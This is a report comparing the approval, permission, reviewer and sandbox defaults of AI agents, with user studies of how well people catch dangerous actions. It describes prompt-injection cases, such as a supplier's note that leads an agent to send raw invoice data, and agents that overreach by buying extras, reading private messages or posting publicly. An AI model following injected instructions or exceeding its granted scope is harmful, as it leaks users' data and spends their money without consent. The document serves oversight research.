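OpenAI has since withdrawn agent mode and directs users to ChatGPT Work, whose cloud browser also runs on a remote computer but has permissions that users can set. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Users can instead let ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it looks unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. The desktop app's browser also asks about new sites, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

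Even after a user allows a site, OpenAI has designed ChatGPT to ask again before an action there that is hard to reverse or commits the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. This second check is harder to get right because ChatGPT has to recognize that clicking a particular button will commit the user, whereas software can check a site by comparing its web address with a list.

When a site requires a login, ChatGPT pauses and shows a form where the user enters the password. The password is hidden from the model, and a separate model first checks the request for signs of phishing. OpenAI introduced this form on August 25, 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The login lasts until it expires or the user clears it, so ChatGPT can use the account in later tasks without asking for the password again.

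ChatGPT can also work through connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". Unless another setting or policy applies, ChatGPT uses "Allow low-risk actions", which lets it carry out low-risk actions without asking. Riskier actions may need confirmation or fail. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, editing or deleting a file, changing who has access to something, and buying things. These are only examples, so users can't be sure in advance which actions will trigger a prompt.

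By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve both the message and the recipients before it sends anything through Apple Messages, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026).

### Dots and payments

Dots are OpenAI assistants that look for ways to help before the user asks. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds on its own that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy, but waits for the user's approval before starting a refund request.

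Payments through OpenAI's Wallet have a stricter check. The user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then authorizes the purchase with biometrics such as Face ID or Touch ID, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026). Even if a malicious web page persuades a dot to buy something, the dot can't authorize the payment without the user's face or fingerprint. Wallet also hides the real card number from the agent and the shop.

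This protection covers only payments that go through Wallet. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that dots can now also log in to websites through a password manager. If a shop already has the user's card on file, a dot that logs in there might be able to order without Wallet, and the user would then depend on the dot to recognize that it should ask.

Sharing information can do harm too. Michael and Roesner cite a Guardian report from September that Meta's Muse gave out a user's home address without permission. Muse competes with OpenAI's Dots, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

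### Claude's move to auto mode

On September 16, 2026, Anthropic began to merge Claude's chat with Cowork, so that any conversation can become an agent task, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who last chose Manual mode keep it. On Enterprise plans, new tasks still start in Manual mode except in the Chrome side panel, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

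Auto mode works much as it does in Claude Code. Anthropic says it used its Claude Code tests to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but that the published results apply only to Claude Code. Those results are therefore weak evidence of how well the reviewer can spot an email to the wrong person.

The mode and the individual tool's permission together determine what happens when Claude uses a connected service. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists the combinations as of November 2026.

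| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without review, unless the service marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | The user decides | The reviewer decides | Runs |
| Always ask | The user decides | The user decides | The user decides |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

"Needs approval" therefore guarantees a prompt only in Manual mode. Anthropic now documents this and has started to roll out "Always ask", an option that was missing when Michael and Roesner tested Claude. The new setting covers one tool at a time, so Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking. Users who chose "Always allow" earlier to stop prompts may not expect that, in auto mode, it usually exempts the tool from the reviewer as well.

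Since July, Claude has been able to send email through Microsoft 365 if an administrator enables it. In auto mode, the new default, Claude can send an email before the user has seen the final text, even when the sending tool is set to "Needs approval", unless the organization requires its own approval. Anthropic recommends that people watch closely or consider Manual mode when money, messages in their name or important files are at stake. Those cases make up much of an email assistant's work, so it would be safer for sending tools to start on "Always ask".

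Some limits apply in every mode. Cowork needs the user's permission to permanently delete files. In the browser extension, Claude must ask before entering potentially sensitive information into a website, granting an authorization or changing permission settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Anthropic also prohibits the extension from making purchases, creating accounts, trading investments and permanently deleting emails or files. In the extension's original pilot, users could still confirm a purchase, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*.

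The same list prohibits Claude from following instructions it finds in emails or web pages. Claude can still break this rule, because it has to recognize such an instruction to ignore it, and prompt injection works by preventing that recognition.

| Action | ChatGPT with default settings | Claude in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Open a new website | The user decides | The reviewer decides, except on some sites where the user approves every action |
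| Send an email from a connected account | May ask the user | The reviewer decides if the tool is on "Needs approval" |
| Buy something on a website | The user decides | The browser extension may not do it |
| Delete a file permanently | May ask the user or refuse | Cowork asks the user; the browser extension may not do it |

### What a connected account allows

When a user connects Gmail to an assistant, Google shows what access the assistant's maker is requesting. If the user agrees, Google issues a token, a kind of digital key, and then accepts any request that the token covers. Google doesn't know whether the assistant asked its user first. Later approval prompts come from the assistant's own software and control only when the assistant uses access it already has.

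Someone who connects a mailbox to find one receipt may give the assistant access to every message in it, including medical letters and password-reset links. The assistant might next ask for permission to send a single reply, and that request doesn't show how much of the mailbox it can read. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can use connected information to suggest prompts before the user asks for anything, and may save some of it as memories. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents that found the same mismatch between the permissions people select and the broader ones that take effect.

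An agent in a logged-in browser can attempt nearly anything the user could do on the site, including changing the account's settings, while a token limits the agent to certain kinds of access. OpenAI advises people to use a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the task. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* also tells users to review the requested access before they agree, and says they can review their connected accounts later.

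Switching to a stricter permission level doesn't end ChatGPT's access to a connected account. If a user sets Gmail to "Always ask", ChatGPT prompts more often but keeps its access until the user disconnects the account.

| What the user wants to stop | How to stop it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's access to a connected account | Disconnect the account under Apps or Plugins in the settings | Memories and past chats, which have separate controls |
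| A scheduled ChatGPT task that reads new email | Pause or delete the task | The Gmail connection |
| A login in ChatGPT's cloud browser | Clear the site's cookies in the cloud browser settings | Any saved permission to visit the site |
| Claude's use of one tool in a connected service | Set the tool to "Blocked" | The service's other tools |
| The Chrome extension's standing permission for a site | Remove the site in the extension's settings | The user's own login in Chrome |

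Disconnecting Gmail also stops ChatGPT from monitoring the mailbox, according to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*. Some providers also let users remove an assistant's access through the provider. This is more dependable because the provider then rejects the assistant's requests regardless of the assistant's settings. Removing access can't take back anything the assistant has already read or passed on.

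## Where do the defaults agree, and where do they differ?

Of eleven agents that run on the user's own computer, eight ask a person before they install a package or force-push to a shared branch. The agents split about evenly on whether to ask before editing a project file. These differences have little to do with a product's country or licence. Three products turn on a sandbox or an automated reviewer by default, and they ask about fewer actions. All but one of the others rely on approval prompts.

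### Six actions in eleven products

The table covers an interactive session in a project the user trusts, with no saved rules. The email goes through a connected tool, usually over MCP. "Asks" means a person decides, and "reviewer" means an automated reviewer does. "Undocumented" means the answer isn't clear from the maker's description of the default.

| Product | Edit a project file | Run the tests | Install a package | Read a file outside the project | Force-push to a shared branch | Send an email |
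|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (November 2026) | Runs | Reviewer | Reviewer | Asks the first time | Reviewer blocks it, unless the user specifically approved it | Reviewer |
| Codex (September 2026) | Runs | Runs in the sandbox | Asks | Runs | Asks | Asks if the tool has a "destructive" label; otherwise undocumented |
| Copilot in VS Code (November 2026) | Undocumented | Asks | Asks | Undocumented | Asks | Asks |
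| Cursor (October 2026) | Runs | Runs in the sandbox | Runs in the sandbox | Runs | May run in the sandbox; otherwise reviewer | Reviewer |
| Gemini CLI (undated documentation) | Asks | Asks | Asks | Undocumented | Asks | Undocumented |
| Grok Build (July 2026) | Asks | Asks | Asks | Undocumented | Asks | Asks |
| Kiro's terminal program (November 2026) | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
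| OpenClaw (after version 2026.8.1) | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs as a shell command; undocumented for other tools |
| Qwen Code (version 0.17.0) | Asks | Asks | Asks | Undocumented | Asks | Asks, unless the user trusts the server |
| Kimi Code (November 2026) | Asks | Asks | Asks | Apparently runs, except for secret files | Asks | Asks |
| Qoder app (undated documentation) | Apparently runs | Asks | Asks | Apparently runs | Asks | Undocumented |

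The entry for force-pushing in Cursor is an inference. Cursor runs a command without review if it can work inside the sandbox, and the sandbox allows connections to github.com. A force-push to a GitHub repository could therefore go through without a person or the reviewer checking it, if Git can log in from inside the sandbox. If the push fails there, the agent can retry it outside, and the reviewer judges the retry.

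None of these defaults makes any of the six actions impossible. Claude Code comes closest by blocking force-pushes, but the user can lift the block.

Seven products prompt the user before a test run, a package install or a force-push. The user has to notice that the force-push could erase a colleague's work and that the test run almost certainly couldn't. Codex separates the three by whether they need network access, so it runs the tests without a prompt but prompts for the install and the force-push. This is a crude test of risk, but it removes the most routine of the three prompts. Claude Code's reviewer can distinguish all three, if it judges them correctly.

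Reading a file outside the project is the least documented of the six actions. This gap matters because login keys and private documents are usually stored outside the project, and prompt injection attacks often start by reading them.

The number of products that ask for approval is a poor guide to how often people see a prompt, since some products have many more users than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. Twelve used Claude Code, seven used GitHub Copilot and four used Codex. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional network, so these numbers aren't market shares, but they suggest that a few products account for much of the use.

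### What the differences follow

All three Chinese tools ask for approval before running the tests, but three of the seven American ones don't. This is weak evidence of a national difference, because the American tools Gemini CLI, Grok Build and Kiro handle edits and commands in much the same way as the Chinese tools Qwen Code and Kimi Code. Qwen Code also inherited its basic default from Gemini CLI's code.

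Licensing explains even less of the difference. OpenClaw and the programs around the model in Codex and Gemini CLI are all open source, but by default Codex runs the tests in a sandbox, Gemini CLI asks before running them, and OpenClaw runs them without asking or using a sandbox.

Where the agent runs matters more, and two companies provide a fairly clean comparison. Cursor's local agent sends some actions to a reviewer, while its Cloud Agents never ask for approval. Kiro asks about nearly everything on the user's computer but approves every action by default in Kiro Web. Each pair has the same maker, so differences between companies can't explain the gap.

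Running an agent remotely removes the reason for an approval prompt only when the possible harm is limited to the user's machine. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, still prompts the user before a payment, which is equally binding wherever the browser runs.

A product's intended users don't reliably predict its defaults. ChatGPT and Claude both serve the general public, but Claude's apps now send a reviewer many actions that ChatGPT would ask the user about. Defaults sometimes also vary by type of customer within a single product. For example, Claude Cowork keeps Manual mode as the default for most new tasks on Enterprise plans, where an administrator is responsible for the result.

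The clearest difference among the eleven products is whether they start with a control other than approval prompts. Codex starts with a sandbox, Claude Code with a reviewer and Cursor with both, and none of the three asks before running tests. The seven that do ask either leave such controls off by default or don't document any that are on. This pattern is partly by design, since companies build sandboxes and reviewers to replace prompts. OpenClaw is the exception, because it has dropped the prompts but turns on neither control by default.

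### How Wang and colleagues placed 21 products

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the broadest published comparison of how agents involve people in security decisions. It covers 59 academic papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. For the products, it draws on documentation, engineering blogs, safety reports and public accounts of incidents.

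Two researchers independently sorted a random fifth of the papers and products and reconciled their categories. One of them then sorted the rest, and the other spot-checked the work. They ended up with five kinds of mechanism.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Papers | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Sets which files, tools and networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
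| Runtime approval | Allows or refuses individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification | Writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling | Marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Nothing extra; the system checks actions against the original request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues then placed the products by how much security they offer and how much work they demand of the user, and described three clusters:

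- **High security, high burden:** Codex, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Bedrock, which start with tight limits and ask often.
- **Low security, low burden:** the open-source coding agent Aider and early versions of Replit Agent, which start with few limits.
- **The middle:** Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot CLI, Manus and most other well-known agents, which ask for approval but let users save an "always allow" answer.

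They found only research systems in the remaining corner, high security with little work for the user.

The positions are the researchers' judgements, made without counting prompts or testing attacks, and some fit badly with their own evidence. They put Codex among the products that ask frequently, but elsewhere they note that it approves sandboxed operations automatically and prompts only at the sandbox boundary. At the time, Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. For ordinary coding, Claude Code probably interrupted people more than Codex did, unless they had saved many approvals.

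Michael and Roesner tried Codex a few weeks later and also found that it relied partly on frequent prompts, which lends some support to this view. However, their tests included email, and Codex's sandbox doesn't cover connected services. The burden of a default depends on the task, so giving each product a single position hides much of the variation.

Wang and colleagues describe OpenClaw's agent layer as denying actions by default, but that description may have been out of date within weeks. OpenClaw switched to unrestricted commands in April 2026, the month their survey ended.

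### Mechanisms that only papers had

Wang and colleagues name four research systems that aim for strong security with little effort from the user, and report that no product had adopted these systems' mechanisms. By late 2026, major products had defaults that closely resembled two of the four ideas.

| Idea | Research system | Result reported | Closest default in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person only about risky actions | RTBAS | Stopped all targeted attacks, with a 2% loss of utility | ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" |
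| Check each action against the user's request | TaskShield | 2.07% of attacks succeeded | Claude Code's auto mode, in part |
| Record what each tool or agent may do, and check before every call | CaMeL | Provable security on 77% of tasks | No close match in the eleven products |
| Generate a policy for the task at hand | Conseca | None given | No close match in the eleven products |

The match with TaskShield is partial. TaskShield checks whether an action serves the user's task. Claude Code's reviewer mainly checks for actions on its block list, so it can allow a harmless action that is irrelevant to the task. According to OpenAI, its optional Auto-review considers the user's intent along with the environment, the security policy and the likely impact.

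Both reviewers existed in some form by April 2026, so the count of zero products for intent anchoring was already debatable. Wang and colleagues nevertheless wrote that no deployed system relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That claim was defensible while auto mode was optional, but it is harder to defend now that auto mode is the default and a model can approve most commands in a session without a person seeing them.

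Trust labelling has changed less. In its stricter forms, a label follows data through the agent's work, so that text from an unknown website can't later determine where a private file is sent. Claude Code's reviewer has information about which repositories an organization trusts, but this labels the destination and doesn't follow the data. Wang and colleagues doubt that effort alone explains the lack of adoption, because products hadn't adopted the low-effort versions either. They suspect that people readily judge whether an action is risky but don't naturally think of data as trusted or untrusted.

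### Do the clusters still hold?

The clusters are a reasonable outline of the defaults in April 2026, but the middle one is now out of date. Claude Code and Cursor belonged there because they combined prompts with saved approvals. In April, Wang and colleagues described Cursor's default as automatic file edits with prompts for shell commands. Cursor changed its default in May, and Claude Code began changing its own in August. Both now require much less of the user. Whether they are also more secure depends on how well their reviewers work, which can't be determined from documentation.

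Gemini CLI's position is unchanged, and so is Codex's sandbox. OpenClaw now belongs with the products that start with few limits.

The changes also weaken one of the paper's arguments. Wang and colleagues treated the industry's reliance on people as a "natural experiment" in which 21 independently built products had all kept a person involved, presumably because experience showed that this worked better. If adoption counts as evidence, the later moves by Anthropic and Cursor are evidence against that conclusion. But adoption is not strong evidence of security, since a company may choose a default because it is cheap to build or because users complain less.

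Their other arguments don't depend on what companies do. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out facts that the user knows and a reviewing model can't infer, however capable it is. An attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that checks it. These are good reasons to leave some decisions to a person, but they don't show that a person should approve each command.

In October 2026, two months after Claude Code's change, Salerno and colleagues still described the older defaults as current, writing that the mechanisms in use "all route decisions through the user". They cited Wang and colleagues in the same sentence, but their own literature review mentions commercial agents that leave permission decisions to a model.

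### What the AI Agent Index recorded

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 items of information, including approval requirements, for each of 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. Command-line agents asked for explicit confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. Browser agents usually asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments, but Perplexity's Comet did not stop for such checks once the user had given it a task.

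By late 2026 the contrast had partly reversed. Claude Code and Codex edit project files without asking, while ChatGPT's cloud browser has added a prompt for each new website. So the defaults haven't all moved towards fewer prompts.

The Index also covers business agents, which the coding tools' defaults don't represent. Companies often set up these agents in advance and let an event, such as a new email, start them. In HubSpot's Breeze, actions require approval by default when someone configures an agent, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. The important decision is then the one made at setup, perhaps months before the action and by someone other than the person who would have approved it.

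The Index can't show whether approval defaults differ by country, because only five of the 30 agents came from companies incorporated in China and its findings on approval are grouped by type of agent. It also excludes tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

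### Design is easier to compare than results

Staufer and colleagues, who ran no experiments, and Wang and colleagues, who studied no users, both compare what companies say their products do. This approach can miss errors in the products, such as the unapproved email drafts that Michael and Roesner found when they tested Claude. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) evaluated eight browser agents with 15 measurements, but they studied privacy rather than approval.

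Wang and colleagues observe that the public incidents they collected involved products with open defaults. This is the closest they come to a result, but they don't report how many people used each product or for how long, so a popular product with a safe default could still have more incidents than a little-used one with a dangerous default. Ranking defaults by security would require testing each product on the same tasks and attacks, then counting the harmful actions that got through and the useful ones that were blocked.

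## Do people stop dangerous actions when they are asked?

People usually don't stop dangerous actions if the prompts are frequent and show only a command. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 professional testers, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. People did better in smaller studies that described actions in plain language or explained their consequences, but they still approved roughly a quarter or more of the harmful or unrequested actions.

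### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

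The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these numbers.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
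| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the reviewer model could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the reviewer also blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were apparently hard for people to catch too.

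It matters whether the user can overrule the reviewer, as users can in Copilot's Assisted permissions. If the testers had been able to do this and had answered as they did in the study, only 137 of the reviewer's 937 blocks would have remained. People would probably look more carefully at a rare prompt that a model had already flagged, but Anthropic didn't test this.

Testers also did worse as sessions got longer. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start.

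Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The gap is too large for small choices in the analysis to explain, but the set-up may have affected it. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

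Each tester saw only one planted command, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer blocked in the same sessions. The 89% is hard to interpret without that number, because a reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%.

Anthropic also didn't test what happens when people see fewer prompts, for example because a sandbox handles routine commands, or when the prompts explain the risk. The study is good evidence against asking people to approve one command after another, but it doesn't show how well they would handle a few clearly explained requests a day.

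### Seven actions nobody asked for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing their travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach:

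- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- announcing the trip in a public post

Each participant used one of three permission systems. Under per-action approval, 34 people decided whether to allow each action. Another 44 had an automated reviewer, which could only allow an action or pass it to the person. It allowed eight actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining 35 people set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

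| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on rules and decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than people with the automated reviewer. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned all new participants to the own-rules group, which weakens the randomization. Among people recruited before that, the difference between the own-rules and per-action approval groups was larger, at 25.0 points.

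The rules participants wrote cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. They didn't reliably save time, because participants first had to set them up. Rules might save more time over weeks of use, since people would write them only once.

The comparison between per-action approval and automated review also tests, on a small scale, whether fewer prompts make people more careful. Both groups decided on the same seven overreach actions, but the per-action group also answered eleven harmless prompts and the automated-review group only three. The automated-review group didn't block more of the overreach actions. This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and 18 prompts are too few to tire most people.

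### Why people's own rules blocked less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions across the 35 people in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. Under the "ask" rules, participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133. In all, 148 overreach actions went through, and participants had approved nine in ten of these when asked.

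The choice of "ask" explains why the rules gave little protection, but not why this group did worse than people with no rules. Those people also decided case by case, yet they approved only 40% of the overreach, while the group with rules approved 67% of the prompts it saw. Part of the difference arises because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see a prompt. But the overall result for the group with rules counts those automatic blocks and is still worse. Perhaps people felt that they had already dealt with the risk by writing a rule, though Yan's data can't show whether that is right.

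"Ask" was a sensible choice for spending money because that category covers both the airport ride the user ordered and the lounge pass the user didn't want, so neither "allow" nor "never" fits. Broad categories only partly explain why people chose "ask", though. Every attempt to read private information in the study was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the participants wanted, but they couldn't know in advance what the assistant would try, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

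Some people also changed their minds when prompted. Before the task, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later got a prompt about such an action, and they approved it in 24 of them. People reported a similar sense of control under all three systems, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

### Why approval worked better than in Anthropic's test

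Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach when asked to approve each action, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Most of the differences between the experiments made the task easier for Yan's participants.

Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's task were overreach, whereas Anthropic hid one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. The questions before Yan's task also described several of the problems almost exactly, such as an assistant that reads private messages without being asked, so participants knew what to look for. They only had to supervise the assistant for about 11 minutes, while Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish. Judging a shell command also takes technical knowledge, but anyone can understand "Read your private messages".

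The experiments also count different things as failures. In Yan's per-action group, 30 of 34 people approved the call to the airport, which many travellers might welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. Some of the other approvals may also have reflected real preferences, since a person can decide on the spot that travel insurance is a good idea. Approving a clearly dangerous command is much harder to defend.

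### Showing the consequence instead of the command

An action can look harmless in an approval prompt because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

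Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
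| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last prompt included the facts that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, but left the volunteer to decide whether this broke the user's limits. The last two prompts contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of stating the consequence. Stating it improved results by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each prompt.

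Prompts that state the consequence of an action take longer to answer and lead users to refuse more harmless requests. If one request in 100 is harmful and people behave as they did in the study, a user with the short description would spend about 27 minutes on the 100 prompts, refuse eight harmless requests and have a 45% chance of stopping the harmful one. If the prompts stated the consequence, the user would spend 55 minutes, refuse 14 harmless requests and have a 76% chance. Users would probably become less attentive when harmful requests are that rare. Detailed prompts therefore make more sense for a few serious actions than for every command.

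The volunteers also always saw a correct description of the action's consequence. A real product would have to work out the consequence itself, and in a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations. People who have learned to rely on such descriptions may be less likely to notice violations that the software misses.

### Warnings that interrupt

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested general warnings instead of approval prompts. Its 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had manipulated, for example to favour one job candidate, and were asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% noticed a risk after a single notice at the start, compared with 20.0% who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% who got an alert that interrupted their work. These figures measure noticing a problem, which is easier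 than stopping it. The differences between groups are approximate because the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes.

The interrupting alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web search task, it raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50%. In a travel task, where checking meant comparing prices and routes, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Checking a shell command may be more like the travel task, since it can mean reading a script or finding out what a folder contains.

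Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. People with advanced IT or coding skills noticed slightly fewer risks than other participants with each of the three kinds of warning.

### Offering narrower permissions

A prompt can also offer better options. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, a system that lets users choose what a lasting approval covers. Before an agent reads a file, for example, the user can allow access to that file, its folder or the whole project. ConLeash prompts the user again if a later action exceeds that limit.

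Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt whose "always allow" option covered everything a tool could do. They chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. Saved approvals then let 41.9% of the tool calls run without a new prompt. Yan's participants mostly avoided lasting decisions. One likely reason is that they had to write broad rules before seeing any action, while ConLeash offered narrow rules for an action already on the screen.

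The participants could also write limits in their own words, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits they wrote. It failed on the other three, which were too vague, such as an instruction not to touch the user's photos.

This is encouraging for usability, but the study didn't measure how many dangerous actions people blocked. Only 3 of the 16 participants said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. Someone with that habit could still pick the widest option, though a careless click on a narrow one grants less access.

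### When to ask

Many agents finish a long task before the user checks it. If the second step was wrong, the agent may have to redo everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model for choosing better times to check.

The model starts from the chance that each step is correct. In an eight-step shopping task where each step is 87.5% likely to be right, the chance that all eight are right is 0.875⁸, or about 34%. Checking after every step would catch errors early but take a lot of time. The model therefore chooses the checkpoints that minimize the total expected time for people to confirm correct work, find the first error and redo the steps that follow.

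Zhou and colleagues compared these checkpoints with a single check at the end, in a study with 48 participants and simulated agents. The checkpoints cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Almost all of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less, and tasks with late errors took 4.5% more. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so checkpoints would save less time with a more reliable agent, for which the model would also schedule fewer of them.

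These were ordinary mistakes, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item, and the agent could redo the work. Zhou and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

People can also miss problems when they check finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were easy to overlook. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. Users of a tool that replaces approval prompts with a review of the result can therefore still miss problems at that later stage.

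How often a product should ask is harder to settle, because much of the research uses simulated people. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models protection as rising with the number of prompts and then falling as the reviewer tires, and calls for a study that measures this curve with real reviewers. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) compared six permission designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every scenario. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test comes from real people, but it shows only the part of Turan's curve where the reviewer is tired.

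## How much harm do automated reviewers and sandboxes prevent?

Automated reviewers stop most dangerous actions in the tests Anthropic and OpenAI have published. They do much worse in independent tests where the user's request is vague or a harmless-looking command runs harmful code. Nobody can say how much harm a sandbox prevents by itself, because none of the main tests compares results with and without the sandbox while keeping everything else the same.

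### Two kinds of error

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. These rates are useful mainly when reported together. Some companies report recall instead of the miss rate. Recall is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches, so 90% recall means a 10% miss rate.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each measured both kinds of error. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) also measured both, in an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode using a benchmark called AmPermBench. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, reported only misses.

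| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (March 2026), real overreach | 17% | 0.4% |
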